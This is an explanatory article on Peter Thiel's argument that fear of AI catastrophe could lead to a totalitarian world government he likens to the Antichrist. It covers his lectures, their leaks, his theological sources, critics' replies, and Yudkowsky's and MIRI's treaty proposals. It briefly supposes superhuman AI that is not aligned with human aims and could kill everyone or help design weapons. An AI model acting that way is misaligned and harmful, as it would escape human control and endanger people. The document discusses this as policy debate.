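# Peter Thiel's warning that governing AI risk leads toward one-world government

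## What has Thiel said about AI and world government, and how is it known?

Peter Thiel is an American technology investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal, the data-analytics company Palantir and the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He was also the first outside investor in Facebook. Smith's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* lists the US Department of Defense and the immigration police among Palantir's customers. Thiel backed Donald Trump in 2016, when most of Silicon Valley did not. In 2022 he gave $15 million to a campaign fund for J.D. Vance, his former employee and now vice president, according to the National Catholic Reporter. *The gospel according to Peter Thiel* reports that he is financing Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections. Thiel is a Protestant who calls himself a "small-o" orthodox Christian, meaning that he holds traditional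 beliefs but does not belong to an Eastern Orthodox church. He also calls himself a classical liberal, someone who wants a limited state.

Since 2023 Thiel has argued that fear of catastrophe, including from AI, could lead people to accept a totalitarian world government. He identifies that government, or its leader, with the biblical Antichrist. He has made this argument in public interviews and essays, and at greater length in private lectures, some of which leaked.

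### The terms

In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver who takes Christ's place before the end of the world. Seen & Unseen's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* traces the idea to a text from around the year 100, whose writer thought the "spirit of the Antichrist" was already at work. Thiel uses the word loosely. In an interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, he said that one could think of the Antichrist as "a type, a system, a person". He gave Nero and Napoleon as examples of the type and communism as an example of the system, and said the person would be the last dictator of a world state.

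All three aim at what Thiel calls the one-world state, a single government with effective power over the planet. He compared it to "East Germany with no escape".

In the Book of Revelation, Armageddon is the place where demonic spirits gather the world's kings for a final battle. Thiel uses the name for any catastrophe that would end civilisation, such as nuclear war or runaway AI, and leaves open how literally he means it. The secular term for much the same worry is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

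### The sequence

| Date | Occasion | State of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lecture in Paris | Closed; recollections of people who attended |
| 21 February 2024 | Conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen | Public transcript |
| 8 October 2024 | Two interviews at the Hoover Institution | Public video and transcripts |
| 26 June 2025 | Interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times | Public |
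| 15 September to 6 October 2025 | Four lectures in San Francisco | Off the record; leaked recordings |
| November 2025 | Essay with his friend Sam Wolfe, "Voyages to the End of the World" | Published |
| January 2026 | Talk in Paris | Closed; press reports |
| 15 to 18 March 2026 | Four lectures in Rome | Closed; press reports and Thiel's own later remarks |
| 30 June 2026 | Aspen Ideas Festival, Colorado | Public event |
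| 13 July 2026 | Second essay with Wolfe, on Pope Benedict XVI | Published |
| 28 September to 19 October 2026 | Four lectures in Nashville | Recording banned; leaked recordings of the first two, and attendees' accounts |

### What he has said in public

Thiel's public statements establish his thesis without any leaked material. In early 2024 he talked with Tyler Cowen about politics and theology, and the full conversation is available as the Conversations with Tyler episode *Political Theology*. They discussed the katechon, Greek for "that which restrains", the force that holds back the Antichrist in one of Paul's letters.

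In his Hoover Institution interviews that October, Thiel said much of what he later told paying audiences. In the first, he listed the existential risks that worry other people: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, AI-guided weapons and environmental damage. He granted "some truth to all of them", but added a risk he considered just as great, "a totalitarian one-world government". He argued that nobody could reverse such a government, and that people who fear the other dangers tend to turn to it as the solution. In the second interview, he applied this argument to AI. He said that to stop everyone on earth from programming a dangerous system, a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He expected the Antichrist to look like a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even an effective altruist. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence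 and reasoning, and it funds much research on AI safety.

Thiel hedged more in these interviews than the later headlines suggest. He called the thesis speculative, said he did not know how literally to take the biblical accounts, and acknowledged that his framing might be too dramatic. He ranked AI with the internet of the late 1990s and put himself on the pro-technology side, but said that if he had to score Silicon Valley's debate about AI's dangers, the effective altruists were winning. One reason he gave was that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its human operator, which gives armies a motive to let the drone decide on its own.

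The Douthat interview took the idea to a much larger audience. Thiel told Douthat that people's "default political solution" to existential risk was "one-world governance", a passage The New World quotes. He also said the Antichrist would take over by talking about Armageddon constantly. Heer (2025), writing the following Monday, was among the first critics to respond.

That autumn Thiel and Wolfe published "Voyages to the End of the World" in First Things, an American journal of religion and public life. According to Harici, the essay is mostly about the philosopher Francis Bacon. Thiel discussed it on the record with the journal's editor, Rusty Reno, in the podcast episode *Where Is the Antichrist?*. In December he brought up the Antichrist again in The Spectator's interview *'I want to stop the Antichrist'*.

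### The closed lectures and the leaks

The evidence for the closed lectures varies a good deal from city to city. No one filmed the 2023 lecture in Paris, and no reporter wrote about it at the time. WIRED magazine later reconstructed it from conversations with people who attended, in *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*, which Reader Supported News reprinted. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, mentions further private lectures at the University of Austin.

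Thiel's four San Francisco lectures are the best documented. The Acts 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit aimed at the technology industry, put them on at the Commonwealth Club. Gil Duran, a journalist who stood outside the first lecture, dates it to 15 September in The Nerd Reich's *Inside Peter Thiel's Secret Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Tickets cost $200. Michaelson describes a ban on phones and streaming in *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*. The organisers told the audience to keep the contents off the record.

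That held until 10 October, four days after the last lecture, when reporters who had reviewed recordings published The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private 'Antichrist lectures'* (2025). Duran obtained transcripts and checked them against audio, which he agreed not to release. In The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'* he reported that Reuters and the Guardian also had transcripts and had confirmed them. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, acquired recordings of all four lectures. Duran regards Thiel's message as chilling, while Reason called the lectures "surprisingly libertarian". Listeners with such different sympathies are unlikely to have passed on a forgery, so there is little reason to doubt that the words are Thiel's. Their context is less certain because most readers have only the passages that journalists picked.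 Thiel's organisation did not answer Duran's request for comment.

Thiel may not have minded the leak much. During one of the lectures, he joked that secrecy was "a pretty good marketing shtick" for getting everybody to hear about something (Clarke, 2025, *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'*).

In the leaked recordings, Thiel made much the same argument as in the Hoover interviews, but more bluntly, and he named people. According to the Post, he called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes lines from the leak in which Thiel said that the modern Antichrist would be a "Luddite who wants to stop all science" and paired Thunberg with the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky.

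Less is publicly known about what Thiel said at the next two stops, Paris and Rome. Le Monde and Politico reported a closed-door talk in Paris in January 2026. The Rome series, in March, was invitation-only, and Thiel kept the press out and the venue secret, Lamb reported for CNN in *Peter Thiel's secret lectures on Antichrist in Rome spark debate*. The series drew so much controversy that the Catholic universities first linked to it denied any official part, according to the Associated Press' *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, could only suppose that the talks would resemble the earlier ones. In July, Thiel wrote that he had told the Rome audience that Pope Benedict XVI believed the end times had come.

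The organisers were stricter still in Nashville. Smiley (2026), who attended all four Monday evenings at the Masonic Grand Lodge, recalls in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that guards on the first night collected paper notebooks and pens as well as recording devices. Politico nevertheless obtained recordings of the talks of 28 September and 5 October. Attendees have described those of 12 and 19 October. One account is *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026), whose reporter found Thiel more systematic than before about who the Antichrist might be, but still "hedging his bets". Motycka, in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, reports that Thiel lectured for about six hours without identifying the Antichrist.

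### Pope Leo and Barack Obama

Thiel's earlier targets were mostly activists and researchers. In 2026 he added Pope Leo XIV and, in the autumn, former president Barack Obama.

Thiel was hostile to Pope Leo before the pope issued his main statement on AI. The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Challenges Pope With Secret Antichrist Meetings Near Vatican* reported in March that Thiel had called Leo a "woke American pope" at an Antichrist lecture before going to Rome. In May, Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), his first encyclical (a long papal letter of guidance), on how to protect the human person in the age of AI. Leo asks for a "measured and vigilant approach", as quoted in New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo's New Doctrine on AI* (2026). He calls AI "a valuable tool", warns that it could deepen inequality, and holds that technology built and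 governed by a small elite cannot serve the common good. He has also urged AI companies to build strong ethical guardrails into their models. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's launch. The Catholic Herald (2026) pointed out that Thiel's foundation had sponsored Olah's early career.

Leo also asks his readers to abandon "yet another Tower of Babel", a phrase quoted in ANU's *Good lord, have progressives and Catholics finally found a common enemy?* In the Babel story, a united humanity builds a tower to reach heaven, and God scatters the builders. Leo uses the image to criticize Silicon Valley, but it is close to Thiel's own objection to a world state, which he described at Hoover as "the whole humanity closing in on itself".

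Thiel responded on a public stage in Aspen, saying that the pope was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation, Walters (2026) reported for CNN in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. According to the National Catholic Reporter, his reasoning was that the encyclical might sway American policymakers but Chinese leaders would ignore it, so it would slow only the American side of the race. The audience laughed. Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University, thought the remarks "designed more to provoke than engage".

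Whether or not Thiel was joking in Aspen, his argument there is hard to reconcile with his lectures. In Aspen he objected that AI rules would not apply in China, while in the lectures he warns against rules that would apply everywhere. He could hold both views if he thinks that Western rules would first make America lose the AI race and that a world regime would follow, but the reports from Aspen don't include that reasoning.

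The second essay, First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared two weeks later. It is about whom Benedict XVI, who died in 2022, privately suspected of being the Antichrist. Thiel and Wolfe consider Benedict's successor, Francis, call that theory tempting, and settle on Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a shared ethic for the sake of peace. Küng's project is the closest the essay gets to world government, and it is very different from a licensing rule for AI models. The essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and never mentions Leo or AI rules. Some coverage overstated what the essay says. Fortune's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), for example, wrongly says that Thiel and Wolfe portray the Antichrist as a technocrat who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes".

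Thiel directly attacked Obama and Pope Leo in Nashville, in remarks known from the leaked recordings. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) relays Politico's quotations. Thiel said that many people know AI is unpopular and want to use that to make themselves popular, and that Obama and the pope were both doing so. He said Leo had taken up AI as a crowd-pleasing subject that would distract from the sexual abuse of children by Catholic clergy, and that Obama knew the Democrats had "no ideas" but could "at least oppose AI". Thiel's representatives did not respond to Politico.

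At a fundraiser in September, Obama had told Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House of Representatives, that the party should build a framework for a public conversation on AI policy if it won the House back. He also wanted the party's 2028 presidential hopefuls to put AI among their "central agendas". This was modest advice to one party in one country, and it fell well short of opposing the technology. Thiel, as quoted, criticizes both men's motives. He makes the link to world government in the rest of the lectures, where he treats AI regulation in general as a step toward central control.

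By then he was also at odds with people who build AI. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the industry to slow how quickly models gain new abilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed him. Thiel told the Nashville audience that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". Two years earlier, he had said on camera at Hoover that he thought the effective altruists were winning the argument.

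## How does the argument run from fear of catastrophe to a world state?

Thiel agrees with the effective altruists on one point, that some fears of catastrophe are reasonable. His argument depends on this, because people don't give a government unlimited power over a danger they don't take seriously. He makes the argument piecemeal in conversation, and nearly all of it appears in his two Hoover Institution interviews of 2024.

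1. Technology outside computing has stagnated since about 1970. Thiel sees a great deal of progress in the "world of bits" and "much less in the world of atoms".
2. A society without growth turns zero-sum and authoritarian. When the economy stops growing, one person can gain only at another's expense, and politics becomes "much more autocratic, much more totalitarian".
3. People fear catastrophe, and they have grounds to. In the Conversations with Tyler episode, Thiel said that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously".
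4. The default remedy is global governance. A ban on a dangerous technology fails if one country ignores it, so whoever wants to stop the technology needs power over every country. Thiel finds this reasoning in a 2019 essay by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of existential risk, which he reads as a call for world government and very effective policing.
5. Whoever promises "peace and safety" can take total power. Thiel takes the phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians (5:3) and calls it the Antichrist's slogan. In 1750, he says, it would not have got a ruler very far. It gets a ruler much further when the alternative is "the destruction of all things".
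6. Nobody can undo the result. Thiel expects absolute power to corrupt a world state that has no rival to check it.

Thiel concludes that people should worry about both dangers, but should be "way more worried" about the world state because almost nobody worries about it now. This inference is weak, because a neglected danger deserves a closer look but may still be small. Permanence doesn't make the world state the greater danger either, since extinction is also permanent.

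### Stagnation

In another Hoover Institution interview, Thiel pointed out that in the late 1960s "technology" still meant rockets and new crops as well as computers. He measures the slowdown since then mainly by living standards, and says the average millennial is having a harder time than their parents did at the same age. He also says the world has perhaps a hundred times as many PhDs as in 1924, so even if science still advanced at its old speed, the average PhD would be 99% less productive. The division is correct, but it doesn't establish the cause. The figure would be the same if, as Cowen argues, earlier generations made the easy discoveries.

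Thiel accepts some of that explanation and also blames regulation and poor schooling, but he stresses fear most. He says that after the atomic bomb, science came to look like a "trap that humanity was building for itself", and people slowed down.

Thiel told Robinson that a world with the technology people once expected might have destroyed itself by now. He recalled John F. Kennedy's 1962 standoff with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and asked whether it would have ended well every time. This ties stagnation to fear, but it also complicates his argument, because if he is right, caution may already have prevented a catastrophe without a world government.

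It is also unclear why stagnation should produce one world state instead of many unpleasant national ones. Mulgrave (2026) offers a possible explanation in *Peter Thiel's katechon theology*. In his reading of Thiel, people always tend to gather power in one place, and new technology keeps power divided by creating new forms of power that no central authority yet controls, so power ends up centralised when invention stops.

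AI is a hard case for this theory because it is the field where Thiel sees the most progress, and it may also concentrate power. He reminded Cowen of his old line that if crypto is libertarian, one might as well call AI communist, and added that AI's enormous returns to scale still made him a little uncomfortable.

### The plot hole

Thiel's account of how a dictator could win the whole world starts from two works of fiction: a tale of the Antichrist that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900, and *Lord of the World*, a novel the English Catholic priest Robert Hugh Benson published a few years later. Ferraresi (2025), in an article based on an interview with Thiel, describes Solovyov's Antichrist as a magnetic 33-year-old with a doctorate in theology and a real concern for the environment. The character writes a bestseller that promises universal peace and prosperity.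 Benson's Julian Felsenburgh unites the world under a tolerant socialism that nonetheless excludes Catholics.

Neither author explains how the Antichrist gets people to submit. Thiel calls this the plot hole. He told the Hoover Institution that in both books the Antichrist "just gives these hypnotic speeches where nobody can remember a word".

Thiel explains the worldwide surrender with the atomic bomb. Solovyov and Benson could not explain it, because before 1914 nobody could picture a weapon that threatened the whole planet. After 1945 a writer could explain it easily. Thiel's example is *One World or None*, a 1946 short film that presented worldwide control of atomic energy as a matter of life or death. First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World* also cites J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the bomb's design. He agreed with those who said permanent peace was impossible without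 world government.

In the same essay, Thiel and Wolfe find the full sequence from fear to world government in *Watchmen*, Alan Moore's comic of 1986–87. A billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York, and the Americans and Soviets set up a world government to protect the planet. Thiel and Wolfe write that the billionaire knows the way to secure power is "to scare us about the future".

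In 1946, people were terrified of nuclear war and famous scientists were calling for world government, but none was formed. Thiel and Wolfe attribute this to the Cold War. If they are right, rivalry between great powers was stronger than fear, and it could be again, since the United States and China are rivals today.

Cowen raised a similar doubt. He thought the world was more likely to break up into something like feudalism, and found it hard to imagine China taking over India. Thiel replied that he would have been closer to that view just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that the following years had brought more surveillance than chaos. Cowen then asked which variables would show whether the West was muddling through. Thiel said he did not think it was "a really empirical question", which makes his forecast very hard to test.

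### Girard, Schmitt and the restrainer

René Girard, a French literary scholar at Stanford and a friend of Thiel's, helped shape the religious side of the argument. He held that people copy one another's desires and so come into conflict over the same things, and that communities then restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat. Girard read the Bible's visions of the end as forecasts of human violence that did not require an angry God. Thiel likewise calls the prophecies "just a prediction of what humans are likely to do" with ever more powerful technology. This reading lets him discuss Revelation alongside existential risks.

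Girard also wrote that the Antichrist boasts of bringing the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised but failed to deliver, which is close to Thiel's picture of a humanitarian tyrant. But Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* finds the attempts to trace Thiel's right-wing views to Girard unconvincing.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who allied himself with the Nazis in 1933, held that politics rests on the division between friends and enemies. Thiel applies this to Ronald Reagan's coalition. He asks what a millionaire, a general and a priest would talk about over dinner, and answers that they shared an enemy in communism. Schmitt doubted that all of humanity could unite, because it has no enemy on this planet. A catastrophe that threatened everyone could serve as the common enemy, as the fake aliens do in *Watchmen*.

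Schmitt also brought the katechon, or restrainer, back into political thought. Paul mentions it in two verses of his second letter to the Thessalonians, first as a thing and then as a person. Critical Legal Thinking's *Carl Schmitt* (2018) prints both Greek forms. Paul doesn't identify the restrainer, and later readers have disagreed about it. The early Christian writer Tertullian chose the Roman Empire, and Martin Luther suggested the Church. John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century English theologian, thought it was the existing framework of society and government. Schmitt insisted on finding the restrainer in actual history, and according to Ferraresi this led him to think that the Nazi regime might be holding back something worse.

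Thiel tries to avoid identifying the katechon, or restrainer, with something in this world. Ferraresi reports that the audience at Thiel's Oxford lectures received T-shirts with the slogan "Don't immanentize the katechon". Even so, Thiel suggests anti-communism as the restrainer from 1949 to 1989. He told Cowen that it was violent, hard to justify and "not really that Christian", but that it worked.

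Thiel distrusts restrainers because of what he thinks happened after communism collapsed. In his telling, instead of disbanding, the anti-communists took up President George H. W. Bush's "new world order" and set about governing the world in the name of a defence it no longer needed. He similarly told Ferraresi that secrecy helped the American intelligence services fight communism and then hid their decay. "There's always a risk that the katechon becomes the Antichrist," he said to Cowen. The reason comes from Girard's theory that rivals imitate each other.

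The United States is his main example of that risk. A country strong enough to stop any other from ruling the world is the most likely to end up ruling it. In the leaked recordings of the San Francisco lectures, as Reason quotes them, he called the American empire "the natural candidate" for both katechon and Antichrist, and said it was ground zero of both the one-world state and the resistance to it.

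The idea of a katechon, or restrainer, gives nobody a way to tell a restrainer from an Antichrist in time. Thiel observed that Greta Thunberg could claim to be the katechon that holds back climate change, and that the Antichrist might rise by posing as one. AI safety advocates could make the same claim about AI, and so could Thiel about regulation. He told Cowen that he wouldn't put "too much weight" on the concept.

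The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas, draws a different lesson from them. In "Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires", an essay for the Association of Catholics in Ireland, he hopes for a universal fraternity in which each people keeps its own character. He would rather build that than rely on a restraining power.

### The objections from scripture

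Much of Thiel's case relies on the words "peace and safety" in 1 Thessalonians 5:3, but most interpreters think Paul is describing people who feel secure just before destruction surprises them. The verse doesn't mention the Antichrist, and nobody in it offers safety in exchange for power. The "man of sin", whom Thiel takes to be the Antichrist, appears in 2 Thessalonians. Interpreters often compare the verse with Jeremiah 6:14, where false prophets say "peace, peace" when there is no peace. On that reading, people who warn about AI resemble Jeremiah, and those who tell them to calm down resemble the false prophets.

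The Catholic theologian Douglas Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, rejects the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon. Thiel and Wolfe say a Christian should answer "Neither". Farrow replies that the biblical answer can only be "both", because Armageddon is the Antichrist's doing and also his fate. Arc makes the related point that the Antichrist is part of the Armageddon story in the older sources, while in Thiel's version he gains power by warning of Armageddon.

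Thiel told the Hoover Institution that, in the biblical order, the Antichrist comes first, the world state then "still goes haywire", and Armageddon follows. This makes a world state look even worse, since it would not bring the promised safety. But it also undermines the choice between tyranny and destruction, because tyranny would lead to destruction too.

Thiel and Wolfe look to entrepreneurs to keep technology moving too fast for a world government to capture. Farrow also asks who would then restrain the entrepreneurs, and points to the quantities of public and private data that Palantir handles. Fortune (2026) says more bluntly that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. Thiel's interest in the outcome is a reason to check his premises carefully, though it doesn't refute his argument.

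The sharpest attack came during the Rome visit, from Paolo Benanti, a priest who had advised Pope Francis on AI. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) reports that he compared Thiel's plan to a "theological regime change". Benanti titled his own essay "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?", according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern* quotes a narrower criticism from Wilhelm Guggenberger, the dean of a Catholic theology faculty. He objected that Thiel links the Antichrist and the katechon to particular present-day people and institutions, almost the same warning that was on the T-shirts at Oxford.

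Thiel answers his Rome critics in "The Pope and the Antichrist", published in First Things. He mentions a priest who missed the talk and publicly wondered about burning him, and he calls the alleged heresy political, an offence against "the liberal consensus". He also appeals to Benedict XVI's belief that the end was near. He and Wolfe quote a 2015 letter in which the retired pope wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding", and a 2018 interview in which he spoke of the Antichrist's "spiritual power". They don't defend their reading of the disputed verse, but again call "peace and safety" the Antichrist's slogan.

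Readers disagree about whether Thiel and Wolfe interpret Benedict correctly. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that they have proved their point. Marcello Neri, writing in the Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026), thinks they misread him. In Neri's view, Benedict invoked the Antichrist to attack opponents within the Church, and feared the end of an era of Catholicism more than the end of the world. Even if Thiel is right that Benedict believed in the end times, it doesn't follow that AI rules will bring them on, or that Benedict would have thought so.

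### The argument without scripture

Thiel's friend Lonsdale recommends the Antichrist as a model for secular readers too. Several steps in the argument are political claims that work without the theology. Frightened people may well accept a concentration of power they would otherwise refuse. A ban that has to reach everyone on earth requires a great deal of surveillance, and a world government would be hard to escape. The stagnation thesis is an economic claim and doesn't depend on the theology either.

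Prophecy contributes the expectation that a deceiver is coming and the rule that kindness is a warning sign, and neither has a secular replacement. If scripture foretells a false benefactor, a philanthropist who promises safety fits the description. Without scripture, only the powers he asks for give any reason to worry, since he may be sincere.

Thiel told the Hoover Institution that new technologies are dangerous, but that it is "even more dangerous not to do them". For AI, this means that society should accept more risk in return for growth, and should be suspicious of anyone who asks for sweeping powers to prevent a disaster. That suspicion is healthy, because tyrants have often invoked a threat to justify their rule. But governments have also faced real threats, and the two cases can be hard to tell apart at first, so somebody still has to estimate how large the danger is.

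Thiel's own estimate of AI's power is modest. In June 2025 he again compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s, and told Douthat he wasn't sure it was enough to end the stagnation. Such a technology can still be dangerous, as his example of the self-directed drone shows. But a government that watches every keystroke makes sense only if someone with an ordinary computer could build a system that threatens everybody. Thiel's picture of the world state therefore depends on a much higher estimate of AI than his own.

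AI's progress since then favours the higher estimate. In February 2024 Thiel told Cowen that, from what people had told him, AI would solve all the problems of the US Math Olympiad within three to five years. By late 2026 AI systems had gone far past school competitions and were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They could also often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas the internet of the late 1990s helped people share work they still had to do themselves.

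Mathematics and software belong to the world of bits, so these achievements don't refute Thiel's claim about the world of atoms, but they do make it less safe to assume that the stagnation will last. If AI speeds up medicine, energy and engineering as well, the economy grows and the nasty zero-sum society never arrives. Each year of restraint would then put off more cures and more growth. But if Thiel argues that more capable AI makes caution more harmful, he must also accept that it makes accidents more harmful, because a system that can do a scientist's work can help someone design a weapon.

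Whether a rule is worth having then depends on how much danger it removes and how likely it is to grow into something worse. Thiel's advice on trade leaves room for such rules. He told Robinson that countries should negotiate treaties, provided they send people who deeply distrust free trade and will hold out for good terms. Governments could send similarly skeptical negotiators to work out a limited agreement on AI.

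## Which AI safety advocates does he name, and how have they replied?

Two of the people Thiel attacks by name have worked on how far an international agreement on AI risk should go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher in Berkeley, wants a treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, because he expects it to kill everyone. Nick Bostrom asked how humanity could survive an invention that destroys civilisation by default, in a 2019 essay that Thiel likes to cite. Thiel groups both with the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

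### The wording of the charge

In the first of his San Francisco lectures, according to leaked recordings, Thiel said that in the seventeenth or eighteenth century the Antichrist would have been "a Dr. Strangelove", a scientist doing evil and crazy work. Now, he said, "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and he gave as an example "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* quotes the passage.

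In the second lecture he added Bostrom. Reason quotes him as calling people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

In the Luddite remark, Thiel describes the kind of person the Antichrist would be, "someone like" Yudkowsky, without accusing Yudkowsky of being the Antichrist. Yudkowsky doesn't fit the rest of the description. In the transcripts that The Nerd Reich obtained, Thiel expects "a youthful conqueror" who takes over the world at around 33, though he allows that 66 may be the new 33. Yudkowsky had just turned 46. Thiel also thought Joe Biden and Xi Jinping lacked the charisma, according to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), and he called Bill Gates "very, very awful" but not remotely able to be the Antichrist.

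Legionnaires are only followers, and they could be sincere, since Thiel's Antichrist is a deceiver. The legionnaires remark is still the more serious accusation. In it, Thiel makes a claim about what three living people want, which anyone can compare with what they have written.

### From patron to critic

Thiel helped launch Yudkowsky's career. In 2005 he began funding Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "singularity" is a hypothetical moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. In 2006 Thiel and the institute joined the inventor Ray Kurzweil in creating the Singularity Summit at Stanford. Gizmodo takes this history from *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's book about Sam Altman.

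Besides giving money, Thiel advised the institute, and a party for about a hundred people at his San Francisco home launched the second summit, according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. At the 2009 summit, a panel moderator asked him and Yudkowsky when they had first wanted to change the world. Thiel replied that once he had heard about the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world", according to The New Atlantis. Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him not to. Thiel also spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013 and was a founding investor in OpenAI, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), a post by a rationalist who transcribed one of his interviews.

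In an Oxford Union talk partly transcribed in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), Thiel said the institute's circle had changed while he had not. Around 2003, people in that circle were, in his telling, optimists who thought AI was somewhat dangerous and planned to work hard to make it friendly. By 2015, he said, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and the group had "devolved" into something like a camp at Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert. He said it had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death.

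Thiel said that a post Yudkowsky published in April 2022 finally confirmed his suspicion. In it Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI, saying humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI want what people want it to want). In an earlier version of the talk, Thiel compared this to handing out Kool-Aid at the People's Temple, the cult whose members died in a mass murder-suicide in 1978.

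That comparison gets the post badly wrong. Yudkowsky published it on April Fools' Day, but his pessimism was real. He defined dignity by how much an action improves humanity's odds of survival. He asked people to keep working on the problem even if they expected to fail, and warned against desperate schemes.

Thiel is right that the mood darkened. But his own recollection of 2003 shows that the institute was already thinking about the danger when he was funding it. The change by 2022 was that Yudkowsky had lost hope that anyone would deal with the danger in time. In the earlier talk, Thiel conceded that the problem had been "deeply in the logic of the whole AI program" for decades and that nobody could ever know whether a superhuman AI was aligned, but he didn't say what anyone should do about it.

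His conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan in August 2024 has the same gap. Thiel said he disliked both the effective altruists and "the luddites", but added that if AI's promoters could offer nothing better than a future where humans go to the glue factory like horses, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too". He also described a proposal for "Global Compute Governance", which he attributed to the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. He said that worldwide control of computing power sounded "even worse" than the danger it was meant to prevent.

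### "Programmed" and "brainwashed"

Thiel also complains about the influence of these ideas inside AI companies. At a private dinner in Los Angeles in 2023, he told Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* relays the story from the Wall Street Journal, which took it from Hagey's book. Three years later, in the leaked Nashville recordings, Thiel claimed that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people working on AI.

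OpenAI's board dismissed Altman shortly after the dinner, but the details only partly support Thiel's warning. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a board member, had compiled two long documents of alleged misconduct. He and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had spent months collecting examples of Altman playing employees against each other and bypassing safety procedures, so safety was part of the dispute. But so many employees then threatened to leave that the board took Altman back, and the strength of their support for him reportedly surprised Sutskever. That support counts against Thiel's claim that Yudkowsky had programmed half of them.

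The term "brainwashed" also doesn't distinguish engineers who absorbed a fashionable ideology from those who became worried after working on the systems. Altman dismissed Thiel's warning at the dinner, but by September 2026 he was publicly supporting slower AI development. To apply the term to Altman, Thiel would need to explain what had brainwashed him.

### What Yudkowsky proposes

Yudkowsky does want something drastic. In The Atlantic in 2025, he called on humanity to "put a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty", as quoted by Gizmodo. He argued that current methods don't give anyone enough control over how a smart AI turns out.

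He had made the case more starkly in Time magazine in 2023, where he asked for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs (the computations in which an AI learns from data), with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to track the chips and, as a last resort, to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre in another country by airstrike. He later explained that he had thought governments were very unlikely to agree, until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were more open to the idea than he had assumed. It also seemed undignified to him not even to try to say what ought to be done.

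Researchers at MIRI later turned the demand into a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The coalition would monitor runs as small as a hundredth of that limit.

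The drafters assume that the members won't trust each other, so they rely heavily on verification. The coalition would track AI chips from the factory onward. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost around half a million dollars, would have to keep the hardware in a declared facility open to monitoring. The members would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI systems.

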